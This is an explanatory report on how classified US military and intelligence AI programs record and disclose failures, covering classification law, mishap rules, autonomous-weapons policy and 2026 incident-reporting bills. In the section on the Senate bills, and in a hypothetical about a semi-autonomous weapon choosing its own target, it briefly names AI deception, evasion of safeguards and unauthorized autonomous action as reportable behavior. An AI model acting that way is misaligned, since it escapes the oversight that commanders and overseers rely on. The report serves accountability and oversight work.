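# Safety reporting from classified military and intelligence AI programs

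## Why secret programs are hard to report on

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, guide drones, defend bases against missiles, and sort more intercepted messages and satellite images than analysts could review. These systems sometimes fail. Safety reporting means recording a failure and getting the record to people who can prevent a repeat. In a secret program the record is usually secret too, so people who could act on it may never learn it exists.

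### Incidents and near misses

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or operates outside its approved limits. A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. (Bills before Congress in 2026 have a legal definition of their own.)

Suppose an air-defense battery uses software to sort radar tracks into aircraft and missiles, and the software labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile. It is an incident if the battery shoots the jet down, and a near miss if the operator notices the mistake and cancels the launch. Or suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarize intercepted phone calls, and one summary attributes a bomb threat to the wrong caller. It is an incident if a partner country's police arrest that caller, and a near miss if a second analyst replays the recording and corrects the summary before it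 leaves the building. The terms overlap a little. If a drone strays outside its approved area and hits nothing, that is an incident because the drone left its limits, and it may also be a near miss.

A jet crash leaves wreckage and a bereaved family, but when a bad AI summary leads to an arrest, nobody outside the agency can see the error, and the person arrested may never learn the reason. Near misses leave even less evidence. Often a record exists only because a witness decided to make one.

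### What makes the record secret

*Classified information* is information that a government restricts by law because its release could damage national security. In the United States, the rules come almost entirely from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

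The order sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorized release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave" damage. They must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must concern one of eight subjects. Three of these cover almost any failure of a military or intelligence AI system: weapons systems and operations, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The link to the subject need not be close, because the order requires only that the information "pertains" to it, which a federal appeals court called "not a very demanding verb", according to the Justice Department's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

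To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a *need to know*, which means that an official has decided the person requires that particular information for an authorized government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on one targeting system therefore has no automatic right to read about the failure of another, even if both run on the same underlying model. The engineer would have to request access, which requires first knowing that there was a failure to ask about.

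A *special access program* is a secret program open only to people whom officials have cleared for it by name, in addition to their holding the normal clearance. Normally only a few senior officials, such as the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access rules will not protect it.

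The Pentagon sorts these programs by how much it will admit about them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists, but the existence of an unacknowledged program is itself classified. Waived programs are the most sensitive, and only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees may hear about them. For other programs, the defense secretary must send those committees a report by March 1 each year with a brief description of each program, its major milestones and its costs, according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *10 USC 119*. A program manager could supply all of that without mentioning that the system nearly killed someone that year.

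Secret programs have real reasons to keep failures secret. Describing what a system was meant to do reveals a capability, and describing the conditions in which it failed shows an enemy how to make it fail again. In the intelligence example, nobody could fully explain the mistaken summary without revealing whose calls the agency was listening to.

In 2005 a federal judge accepted this reasoning for explosive detectors at airports, letting the government withhold test data, minimum detection rates and false-alarm rates because the figures would expose weak points in airport security. The Department of Justice lists the case as an example of properly protected information. Detection and false-alarm rates are also among the first things a safety reviewer would ask for when assessing an AI system that picks targets.

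A database of incident reports could be classified even if every report in it is unclassified. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and incident databases are built to find patterns that no single report would show.

### Who needs to know what

The program's own engineers and operators are closest to a failure, and they can repair the system or switch it off. They need all the details, including the logs, the sensor data, the version of the model, and what the operator saw and did. The department's safety staff have to find out whether the same fault exists elsewhere. They need to know the cause and the component involved, but often don't need to know what the mission was.

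An *inspector general* investigates an agency from inside it, but independently, and reports to the agency's head and to the legislature. Inspectors general and legislators want to know whether somebody broke a rule or ignored a warning, so names, dates and decisions are more useful to them than code. Legislators can also cut off a program's funding or change the law, but they need evidence of more than one event to do so.

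Allies who operate the same system, or whose pilots fly near it, need to know what to avoid and for how long. An instruction to keep the battery out of automatic mode near friendly aircraft might be enough. Even that instruction has to go through *foreign disclosure*, the process for deciding whether classified information may be shared with another government.

A rival needs to know only that the event was an accident, that it is over, and that no attack is under way. The public needs enough information to judge whether the government should be using such systems at all. At a minimum, it needs to know that the event happened, who was hurt, and whether anyone has dealt with the cause. Audiences further from the program mostly need less detail, but they don't need it less urgently. A rival with forces on alert may need its information within minutes, before the program's own engineers know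 what went wrong.

### The ban on classifying mistakes

Section 1.7 of *Executive Order 13526* forbids American officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". An official who knowingly, willfully or negligently breaks this rule faces the same administrative penalties under the order as one who leaks classified information, from a reprimand to removal, though a leaker can also face criminal prosecution.

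The order is still in force, and the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), director Michael Thomas named the order as the source of the current rules.

The ban is narrow because it depends on why an official classifies information. Classifying a report to spare a general embarrassment violates the order, but classifying it because it describes a radar's blind spot does not, even if the report makes the general look bad. In a 2018 case about State Department records, a federal court held that embarrassing passages could stay secret because officials had independent grounds for classifying them.

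Intent to conceal is also hard to establish because most classification decisions copy earlier ones. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the last government-wide counts, from 2017: 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries over a marking from an earlier document or a classification guide. Whoever writes up an AI failure will most likely be making a derivative decision. If the guide lists the system's performance as Secret, the report is Secret even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

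An outsider who suspects abuse has few ways to prove it. Only authorized holders, people already allowed to read the information, can formally challenge its classification. Members of the public can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. But according to ISOO, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadlines. Requesters also have to know what to ask for, and an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record if the record's existence is classified.

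Requesters can still go to court. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge may examine a claim of secrecy afresh, but the appeals court in Washington asks for little more than "a plausible assertion that information is properly classified". In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) graded the written justifications that agencies had submitted to courts and compared the grades with the outcomes. Courts that received a substandard justification upheld the government's claim 76.2% of the time, and the quality of the justification made no statistically significant difference to who won. A record can be properly classified even if the agency justifies it badly, but these results make an agency's victory in court poor evidence that it obeyed section 1.7.

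Closer scrutiny can lead to the release of withheld records. In 1981 the *Washington Post* requested records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The request covered 2,000 documents totaling 14,000 pages, and the court took the rare step of appointing a special master, an outside expert who examines evidence on a judge's behalf. Seven years into the case, the special master reviewed a sample and raised doubts. The Pentagon then looked again and released numerous documents, including, Perlin recounts, the text of an Associated Press news report.

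The leading American case on secrecy in lawsuits was a dispute over an accident report. In 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and nine of the 13 people aboard died. The widows of three civilians sued and asked for the Air Force's investigation report. The Air Force would not show it even to the judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal and established the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The widows settled for $170,000.

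The Air Force declassified the crash reports in 1996, and they revealed little about the bomber's mission, according to the ABA Journal. They did show negligence by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The families went back to court and argued that the Air Force's sworn statements had been false because the secret project had nothing to do with the crash, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. A federal appeals court unanimously found no fraud. The plane had carried secret equipment and the cause of the crash was embarrassing, but outsiders had to wait 48 years to see how much of the paperwork concerned the equipment.

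Unclassified records may also become harder to obtain. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for broad new authority to withhold "controlled unclassified information" from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. With that authority, a defense secretary might be able to withhold an incident report that contained no classified information.

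### Silence or disclosure

One argument for keeping flaws in military AI secret is that they take time to fix. Repairing a system may mean gathering new data, retraining the model and testing it again, and the armed forces may have to keep using the old version meanwhile. If a rival learns during that time that an air-defense battery's software mistakes certain jets for missiles, it knows how to make the battery fire on its own side. Another argument is that operators admit mistakes when they do not expect punishment, and would report fewer near misses if every one reached a prosecutor or a newspaper. For this reason, a *safety investigation*, an inquiry meant to prevent recurrence, normally keeps its testimony from disciplinary and legal use.

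But keeping an accident secret can allow it to happen again. Two programs that buy the same model may share its faults, and if neither hears of the other's accident, the second may discover the fault only by having an accident of its own. Secrecy toward a rival country carries a different danger. A drone that crosses a border because its navigation failed looks the same on foreign radar as one sent deliberately. The government that launched it may be the only one that knows the difference, and if it says nothing, the other government has to guess whether the crossing was intentional.

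These arguments mostly concern different facts, so they conflict less often than they might seem to. Fear that a flaw will be exploited is a reason to keep its technical cause secret, though a weaker one once the flaw is fixed. Fear that people will stop reporting is a reason to protect witnesses and what they told investigators. Neither is much of a reason to withhold the fact that an accident happened, especially from a country that saw it happen.

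If a program is unacknowledged, even one sentence about an accident reveals that the program exists. A rival also has reason to doubt a report without details, since a government that had attacked on purpose might call the attack an accident. To be believed, the government may have to reveal some of the details it most wants to protect.

Governments have faced this choice with bombers, missiles and air defenses for some seventy years, and the record for AI is much thinner. The same five questions can be asked of an accident from any decade:

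1. What triggers a report? The trigger may be a death, a lost weapon, a breach of approved limits or a near miss.
2. Who records the event, and is it the same unit that caused it?
3. Who reviews the record, and does anyone outside the program see it?
4. Who abroad is told, whether ally or rival?
5. How late does the news reach them, and in how much detail?

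## How defense and intelligence agencies record AI incidents today

In the United States, an AI failure in a secret program can be reported through several official channels. Safety officers investigate accidents, oversight officials look into improper intelligence activities, inspectors general take complaints, and intelligence agencies report to congressional committees. Most of these channels are much older than the AI systems now in use. They were designed for crashed aircraft, illegal wiretaps and wasted money, but an AI system can fail badly without causing any of those.

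### Military mishap reports

The armed forces have the most detailed rules, which were written for accidents, officially called *mishaps*. The Department of Defense instruction *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last revised in 2019) applies to every part of the department. None of its 21 exemptions is for secret programs, so a crash in a special access program is still a mishap, even if very few people are allowed to read the report.

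Safety staff first check whether the event caused death, injury, illness or property damage, and whether anyone intended that outcome. The event is a mishap only if it caused such harm and nobody intended it. For any other event, the process ends at this first of nine steps, with advice to "consider treating" it as a near miss under whatever guidance the service or agency has.

The Pentagon's definition of a near miss is close to the one used in this report. Each service must have procedures for collecting and analyzing events too small to meet the Pentagon's thresholds. A service may therefore record a near miss, but no department-wide rule requires anyone to investigate it or report it to the Pentagon.

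An air-defense battery's software might label a friendly jet as an incoming missile. If the battery shoots the jet down, the event is friendly fire, and two separate investigations are mandatory. If the operator cancels the launch, the same software error counts as neither a mishap nor friendly fire, because both require a casualty or damaged property.

Mishaps that do count fall into four classes, and one criterion is enough to put an event in a class.

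| Class | Death or injury | Damage, current threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | A death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million, or a destroyed aircraft |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital | $600,000 |
| C | At least one day off work after the day of the injury | $60,000 |
| D | Any other recordable injury or illness | $25,000 |

The 2019 text has older dollar figures, with Class A starting at $2 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) puts the current Class A minimum at $2.5 million.

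These thresholds suit expensive hardware. The loss of an aircraft normally makes a mishap Class A whatever the aircraft cost, but that rule excludes drones in the three lightest groups, which weigh less than 1,320 pounds. If a $15,000 drone misreads the terrain and flies into a hillside, the loss falls below even Class D, and the service decides how to class it. The rules also exempt damage that testers expected during an authorized test and, generally, accidents at a contractor's plant that involve only the contractor's own people and property. One would expect new AI to fail first in cheap drones, on test ranges and in contractors' laboratories.

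The question about intent causes a different problem, since the instruction has no test for a result that people intended only because software had misled them. If targeting software recommends the wrong building and a crew destroys it, the crew in one sense got the outcome it intended, even if everyone inside was a civilian.

A mishap report must also fall into at least one of six categories: aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicle, ground or afloat. There is no category for software or AI. Investigators must code human error under a common scheme so that analysts can count it across the department, but an analyst looking for every accident in which a model misread its sensors would probably have to search the written descriptions one by one.

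Units must report friendly fire within 48 hours, but the Pentagon's central safety office may not receive notice of a serious mishap, such as a death, for up to 45 days. Under the Pentagon's friendly-fire instruction, reports are supposed to go to Joint Forces Command, which was also meant to keep a database of the causes of friendly fire. The Pentagon closed that command in August 2011, two months after issuing the instruction, but the 2019 revision still lists the command's telephone number.

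Despite its gaps, the mishap reporting system produces statistics that people outside the Pentagon can use. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren released figures showing that the rate of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours had generally risen from 2020 to 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Calculating a similar rate for AI errors would require counting both the errors and the hours of use.

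### Safety and legal investigations

A serious mishap usually leads to both a safety investigation and a legal investigation, which collects evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. Different people must conduct the two investigations, and full-time safety staff must not sit on a legal board. Mishaps in Classes A to C and work-related Class D mishaps get a safety investigation. A legal investigation is mandatory in some cases, including most on-duty Class A mishaps and any mishap likely to attract high public interest.

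Department of Defense rules allow safety investigators to promise witnesses confidentiality when investigating aircraft accidents, friendly fire and accidents involving "complex systems", a phrase that seems to cover most AI-enabled weapons. Investigators must make the promise explicitly, record it, and offer it only to witnesses who would not otherwise cooperate fully. The department must then keep the testimony out of disciplinary cases and legal claims, and refuse requests for it under the Freedom of Information Act. This protection, called the *safety privilege*, also covers the investigators' analysis and conclusions.

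A report can therefore be restricted both because it is classified and because it is privileged. Even an unclassified finding about why a model failed stays inside safety channels unless a service's safety center removes the identifying details, including the date and place. If the accident is so well known that readers would still recognize it, the center may not release the edited version either. After 30 years, the services may release findings if doing so harms neither national defense nor the privilege.

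Congress gets very limited access to privileged reports. Under a 1989 agreement, the chair or senior minority member of either Armed Services Committee can personally request a briefing and read the relevant parts of a report there. They get no advance copy and may not share what they read, even with other members or their own staff.

For serious mishaps involving weapons or information systems, the report must include a hazard analysis by the office that manages the system. That office knows the system best, but it also has a reputation to protect. The instruction calls for a disinterested investigator "whenever possible". The company that trained the model may be the only organization able to explain the error. Its engineers can see selected material if the company and its staff sign nondisclosure agreements, but they can't see confidential witness statements unless they are working directly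 on the investigation. An engineer might therefore see the model's output without learning why the operator believed it.

Lessons are supposed to reach every affected organization in the department, including other users of similar equipment. In a secret program, this duty conflicts with need-to-know rules, and the safety office may not know who else uses the same model.

A military service may sign a reciprocal agreement with the military safety agency of an allied or partner country. The two can then exchange privileged findings about similar aircraft or systems, but never confidential testimony. The service needs such an agreement even to share a version of the findings without identifying details. If an air accident involves another NATO country, the two countries conduct a combined investigation. These arrangements are meant to prevent accidents, and such an agreement would be little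 use to a government that needed to reassure a rival within the hour.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, mainly covers the period before a weapon enters service. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has senior officials review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers look for ways the weapon could fail and attack something its operators did not intend. Once the weapon is in service, an accident goes to the mishap system and is subject to the thresholds just described.

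*Semi-autonomous* weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, generally do not go through the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If such a weapon chose its own target and missed, it would have operated outside its approved limits. That would be an AI incident as defined here, but the mishap rules would not require a report unless something else was damaged.

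Outsiders can't easily tell which weapons the Pentagon has reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for "any particular weapon system".

President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and the update was still pending when Just Security wrote in late July. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department in January to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth six questions about the revision, including how it would prevent AI-enabled systems from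 firing on American troops and what the department had told allies about autonomous weapons it was fielding, according to Gallego's office. Safeguards against friendly fire would not by themselves create a record of near misses.

### Intelligence oversight, inspectors general and Congress

Under DoD Directive 5148.13 (2017), military intelligence units must also report any *questionable intelligence activity*, meaning one they have reason to believe may be unlawful or contrary to an executive order or applicable policy. These reports are normally quarterly. The Pentagon's senior intelligence oversight official reviews them, and they can go on to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small presidential panel.

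A model's mistake, such as the summary that attributed a bomb threat to the wrong caller, doesn't fit this trigger well. If the agency intercepted the call lawfully and the analyst followed the rules, the error isn't "questionable" in the directive's sense. The incident might be reportable if the model had searched Americans' communications without authority, even if nobody was harmed.

The directive also has a faster channel for a *significant or highly sensitive matter*, which units must report immediately. Even a lawful matter qualifies if it could damage the intelligence agencies' reputation or call the propriety of their work into question, for example through press coverage or trouble with a foreign partner. This channel would probably apply if the partner's police arrested the wrong caller, but probably not if a second analyst caught the mistake in time.

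Inspectors general have wider powers because they can audit a program without waiting for an accident or a violation. They could examine an AI system's near misses if they knew about them. They often learn of problems from employees. An intelligence employee may report an *urgent concern*, which by law includes a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. The inspector general normally has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven more days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A complaint made this way is a *protected disclosure*, which means the employee's superiors may not lawfully retaliate for it.

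An AI error that caused no damage could be serious enough to qualify for a complaint, but someone would have to choose to make one. An operator who cancels a mistaken launch may consider it routine and not complain. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence to protect national security, although Congress must be told.

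Under the National Security Act of 1947, agency heads must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any significant intelligence failure, whether or not anybody complains. Agencies have a lot of discretion over what counts as "significant". If a model generated a false warning of an attack and a president read it, that would surely count. A model that mistranslated one conversation in 500 might not, although its errors could do more damage over a year than the false warning.

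### The incident repository and the AI inventory

In November 2023, the Pentagon released a toolkit for responsible AI projects that listed about 70 tools and resources. One was an AI Incident Repository, a "collection of AI incidents and failures" that staff would be able to review to improve later systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. The repository was still in development, and department staff could not yet use it. Guidance on responding to incidents was also in development.

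In the meantime, the toolkit linked to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from civilian AI, such as self-driving cars that hit pedestrians. The database was a reasonable stopgap for teaching, but a program office could not use it to learn that another secret program had just had trouble with the same model.

It is unclear what became of the repository. About a year after the announcement, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published the *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*. The office listed the toolkit among its achievements, along with testing software and guidance on generative AI, but did not mention the repository. In 2026 members of Congress were proposing to require an AI incident program by law, which suggests that the repository had not become one they considered adequate. Neither fact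 proves that the Pentagon abandoned it. The 2023 description presented the repository as a place to keep reports, without specifying who would have to file them.

The same statement explains why the public can't look up which AI systems the Pentagon uses. Civilian agencies must report their uses of AI for a government-wide inventory, but the Advancing American AI Act exempts the Defense Department. The Pentagon said it was building a similar internal list. It also said it had granted no waivers from the risk-management practices that the White House budget office then required for AI affecting people's rights or safety.

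A log of failures is hard to interpret without an inventory of uses. Ten incident reports would be alarming from a system that analysts consult twice a day, but from one that screens a million images a week, so few might mean that operators were not bothering to report.

### The 2024 framework

In October 2024, President Joe Biden's administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, to set common rules for these agencies. The framework applied to AI in *national security systems*, roughly the government's computer systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons remained under Directive 3000.09.

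The strictest rules were for *high-impact* uses, such as identifying people by biometrics for military action or labeling someone a suspected terrorist. Agencies had 180 days to adopt minimum practices for these uses. They had to test a system in realistic conditions, train its operators in how it was likely to fail, and keep monitoring it. They also had to give operators a way to report "unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate, or prohibited uses", whether or not harm had occurred, and protect those who reported. An analyst could have reported the mistaken summary of the bomb threat through this channel, if "uses" is read broadly.

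After that, the handling of a report depended on whether a person or the machine was at fault. The framework required procedures for reporting and investigating *misuse*, in which somebody puts AI to an improper purpose. Agencies also had to consider giving their oversight officials two tasks, though they did not have to assign either one. The first was to inform the agency's leaders about misuse and, depending on the case, the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence or the president's national security adviser. The second was to document "AI incidents" along with the lessons learned. The framework mentioned AI incidents only there, and it did not define the term or name anyone who should receive the documents.

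Agencies had firmer duties to report on how they used AI. Each agency had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI, with the risks of each use and the steps taken to manage them. Each agency's oversight officials had to report to its head at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as practicable, and publish what they could. Agencies also had to update their whistleblower procedures so that staff could raise concerns about AI that harmed safety, privacy or civil liberties.

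An agency's chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The grounds included an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Nothing in the wording prevented an officer from waiving the operators' reporting channel. The officer had to notify the national security adviser within three days of granting a waiver. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish the total number of waivers each year, including those for secret systems, but did not have to describe them publicly.

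### Intelligence Community Directive 505

The intelligence agencies turned much of the framework into their own rules. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025), on January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration left office. The directive comes closer than any of the other documents to covering errors that harm nobody.

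Directive 505 requires each agency to have a process for responding to "unexpected, inaccurate, or unintentionally biased" outputs. The agency must tell users how to give feedback, receive and answer their reports, and, where necessary, correct performance that falls outside expectations. The wrong name in the bomb-threat summary is an inaccurate output, so the analyst who caught it could report it through this process. The agency's chief AI officer would be responsible for the process.

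A report of an inaccurate output could easily stay inside the agency. Directive 505 has separate procedures for sending reports of misuse to the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, but for inaccurate outputs it refers only to whatever oversight reporting already applies. An agency must notify that officer "as soon as practicable" of unexpected changes to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. A sudden fall in the accuracy of a shared translation model could meet that test, but a single bad translation almost certainly would not.

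The directive also provides for a shared registry of AI models. Agencies must register every model they have, and staff across the community should be able to search the entries, though models too sensitive for that can go into separate registries. The chief AI officer must also set up procedures for telling the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon when a contractor's system shows safety or security risks. Together, these measures would let a safety officer find other programs that unknowingly rely on the same faulty model, at least outside the most secret ones.

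Directive 505's classification rules can limit who may read an AI incident report. If an AI system could reveal or recreate the classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification and the tightest access restrictions of all that data. If a model has read one file from a special access program, its garbled summary of an ordinary phone call may carry that program's markings, and so may any incident report that quotes the summary. Staff can apply a lower marking if classification guidance supports it, but someone with access to the guidance has to make that extra decision.

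Most of the directive does not apply to a free public chatbot that agency staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. It also does not apply to tests of a product that an agency is considering buying, so a serious failure in a trial need not be reported through these channels.

It is unclear whether Directive 505 is still in force. The Trump administration made technical amendments to it in 2025, after revoking an order on diversity, and left its AI provisions in place. But the directive bases its minimum risk practices on NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, both of which the White House has since withdrawn. The office has a copy on its archive website, which does not settle the question.

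### The 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the Biden rules with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. Its main aim is to deploy AI faster, so agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deployment and make the most advanced commercial models widely available to national security staff. They must also make sure that their systems are reliable and controllable, and that no company can switch off or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

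NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the 2024 framework. This immediately ended presidential backing for the yearly inventory sent to the national security adviser, the public count of waivers and the operators' reporting channel. Agencies may have kept such practices under their own policies, since the memorandum requires them to revise those policies only after new guidance comes out.

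The memorandum left most of the detail to a policy on governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were to issue the policy within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The memorandum does not specify what agencies must report, to whom or how quickly, so the policy could require a report of every malfunction or only an annual count of the systems an agency has bought. The policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate.

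A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due by the same date. It might impose stricter reporting duties on secret programs or exempt them from the public duties. An update to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must now review every year, was also due by then.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether the cause is an attack or a technical fault. This is broader than the Pentagon's definition of a mishap because it does not depend on injury or damage. An air-defense battery that mislabels a friendly jet would fit it. But the term appears only in the list of definitions, and the memorandum gives no agency a duty that uses it. It may be there for the later policy to use.

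The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, for example by restricting military use of their models, unless the agency head grants an exception. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The public text sets no deadline for reporting AI system failures.

Like NSPM-11, the 2024 framework was weak on malfunctions. It mentioned incidents but did not require anyone to report them up the chain of command. Its advantage was that it required several records that an inspector general or a committee could ask to see. Whether NSPM-11 is an improvement depends on the policy it ordered and on the annex.

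### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Each major defense organization must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess and manage a system's risks throughout its life. Like the American framework of the same year, JSP 936 mostly covers how to make a system dependable and gives less detail on what happens after it fails. Serious military accidents go to the separate Defence Safety Authority, which can convene a formal inquiry. The ministry publishes many of the resulting reports with the sensitive passages removed, so there is a fair chance that a fatal British AI accident would lead to a public account, but a much smaller chance that a near miss would.

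China and Russia have published far less about how their armed forces handle such failures. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for human control over weapon systems and caution in the military use of AI, but described no procedure for reporting accidents. Russia has argued in UN talks that existing international law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. An American officer who detected a stray Chinese or Russian drone could learn little from public sources about who on the other side was recording the event, or whether anyone there had authority to explain it.

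## The 2026 bills for a Pentagon AI incident program

In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to make the Pentagon find out when its AI goes wrong. A House Armed Services subcommittee drafted the broadest, a department-wide incident program, for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the bill is an attractive place for AI rules because it is one of the few that Congress treats as certain to pass. Two Senate bills were narrower and put most of their duties on the companies that supply AI models.

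### Section 1501 of the House bill

The subcommittee released its draft in May 2026. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would cover AI that the Defense Department develops, tests, buys, fields or operates. That includes the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, but not the CIA. The law firm Wiley, which advises government contractors, wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

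A *covered AI incident* is an event in which an AI system does any one of four things:

1. It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
2. It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails.
3. It materially degrades mission performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test.
4. It operates in a way that could, "under reasonably foreseeable circumstances", have caused significant unintended harm.

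The fourth part covers near misses. Section 1501 would require a report when an air-defense operator cancels a mistaken launch, which the current mishap rules do not require. The third part could cover gradual failures, such as a translation model that becomes less accurate after an update. No part depends on a dollar figure, so a drone's price would not affect whether an incident must be reported.

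The program would also collect *covered AI vulnerabilities*, which are weaknesses that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or cause unintended behavior. A weakness would be reportable even if it had never caused a problem in operation, for example if a tester found that a certain paint pattern made an image classifier mistake buses for missile launchers.

The defense secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting to one designated official, but the text doesn't define "prompt" in hours or days. That official would put reports into a standard form, look for recurring failures and issue alerts. The official would also sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within the program or only locally.

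For department-wide and program-level matters, the official coordinates whatever response the secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting the system or restricting its use. Only department-wide matters have mandatory steps. For these, the secretary must require a written corrective action plan, and validation that the plan's measures are in place before operational use continues.

This last requirement is weaker than it looks, because the validation only has to establish that the measures, "if any", have been implemented, not that they worked. Retesting is optional. There will also be pressure to avoid the top category, since a commander in the middle of a campaign won't want to lose a targeting tool while someone writes a plan.

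Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report incidents and vulnerabilities through a protected disclosure process. If a person reported in good faith, the department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone".

Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send a report to the congressional defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers). It would have to include the number of incidents and vulnerabilities reported, how the official had sorted them, the main trends and corrective actions, and any recommended policy changes. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The text does not require the secretary to publish it.

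The text also does not require the secretary to describe any individual incident. It sets a year for each report but no date, so two reports could be almost two years apart. Congress can ask about a particular event, but only if legislators already know that something happened. For example, the June version of the bill, the U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), calls for a report on the civilian harm investigation concerning the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Iran.

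### The two Senate bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 sets firm deadlines, unlike section 1501. It applies to companies that supply frontier models, which it defines as large models that the defense secretary designates as significant for national security.

Such a company would have 72 hours from discovery to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), attempted espionage by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior" that it had not already disclosed. The bill's examples of such behavior include deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action.

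The company would report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon would pass the report to at least six other recipients, including the contracting officer, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the House and Senate Armed Services committees. The same deadline would apply if the Pentagon discovered the incident itself. Each notice would have to identify the affected model and assess the effect on missions, as far as the Pentagon knew at the time.

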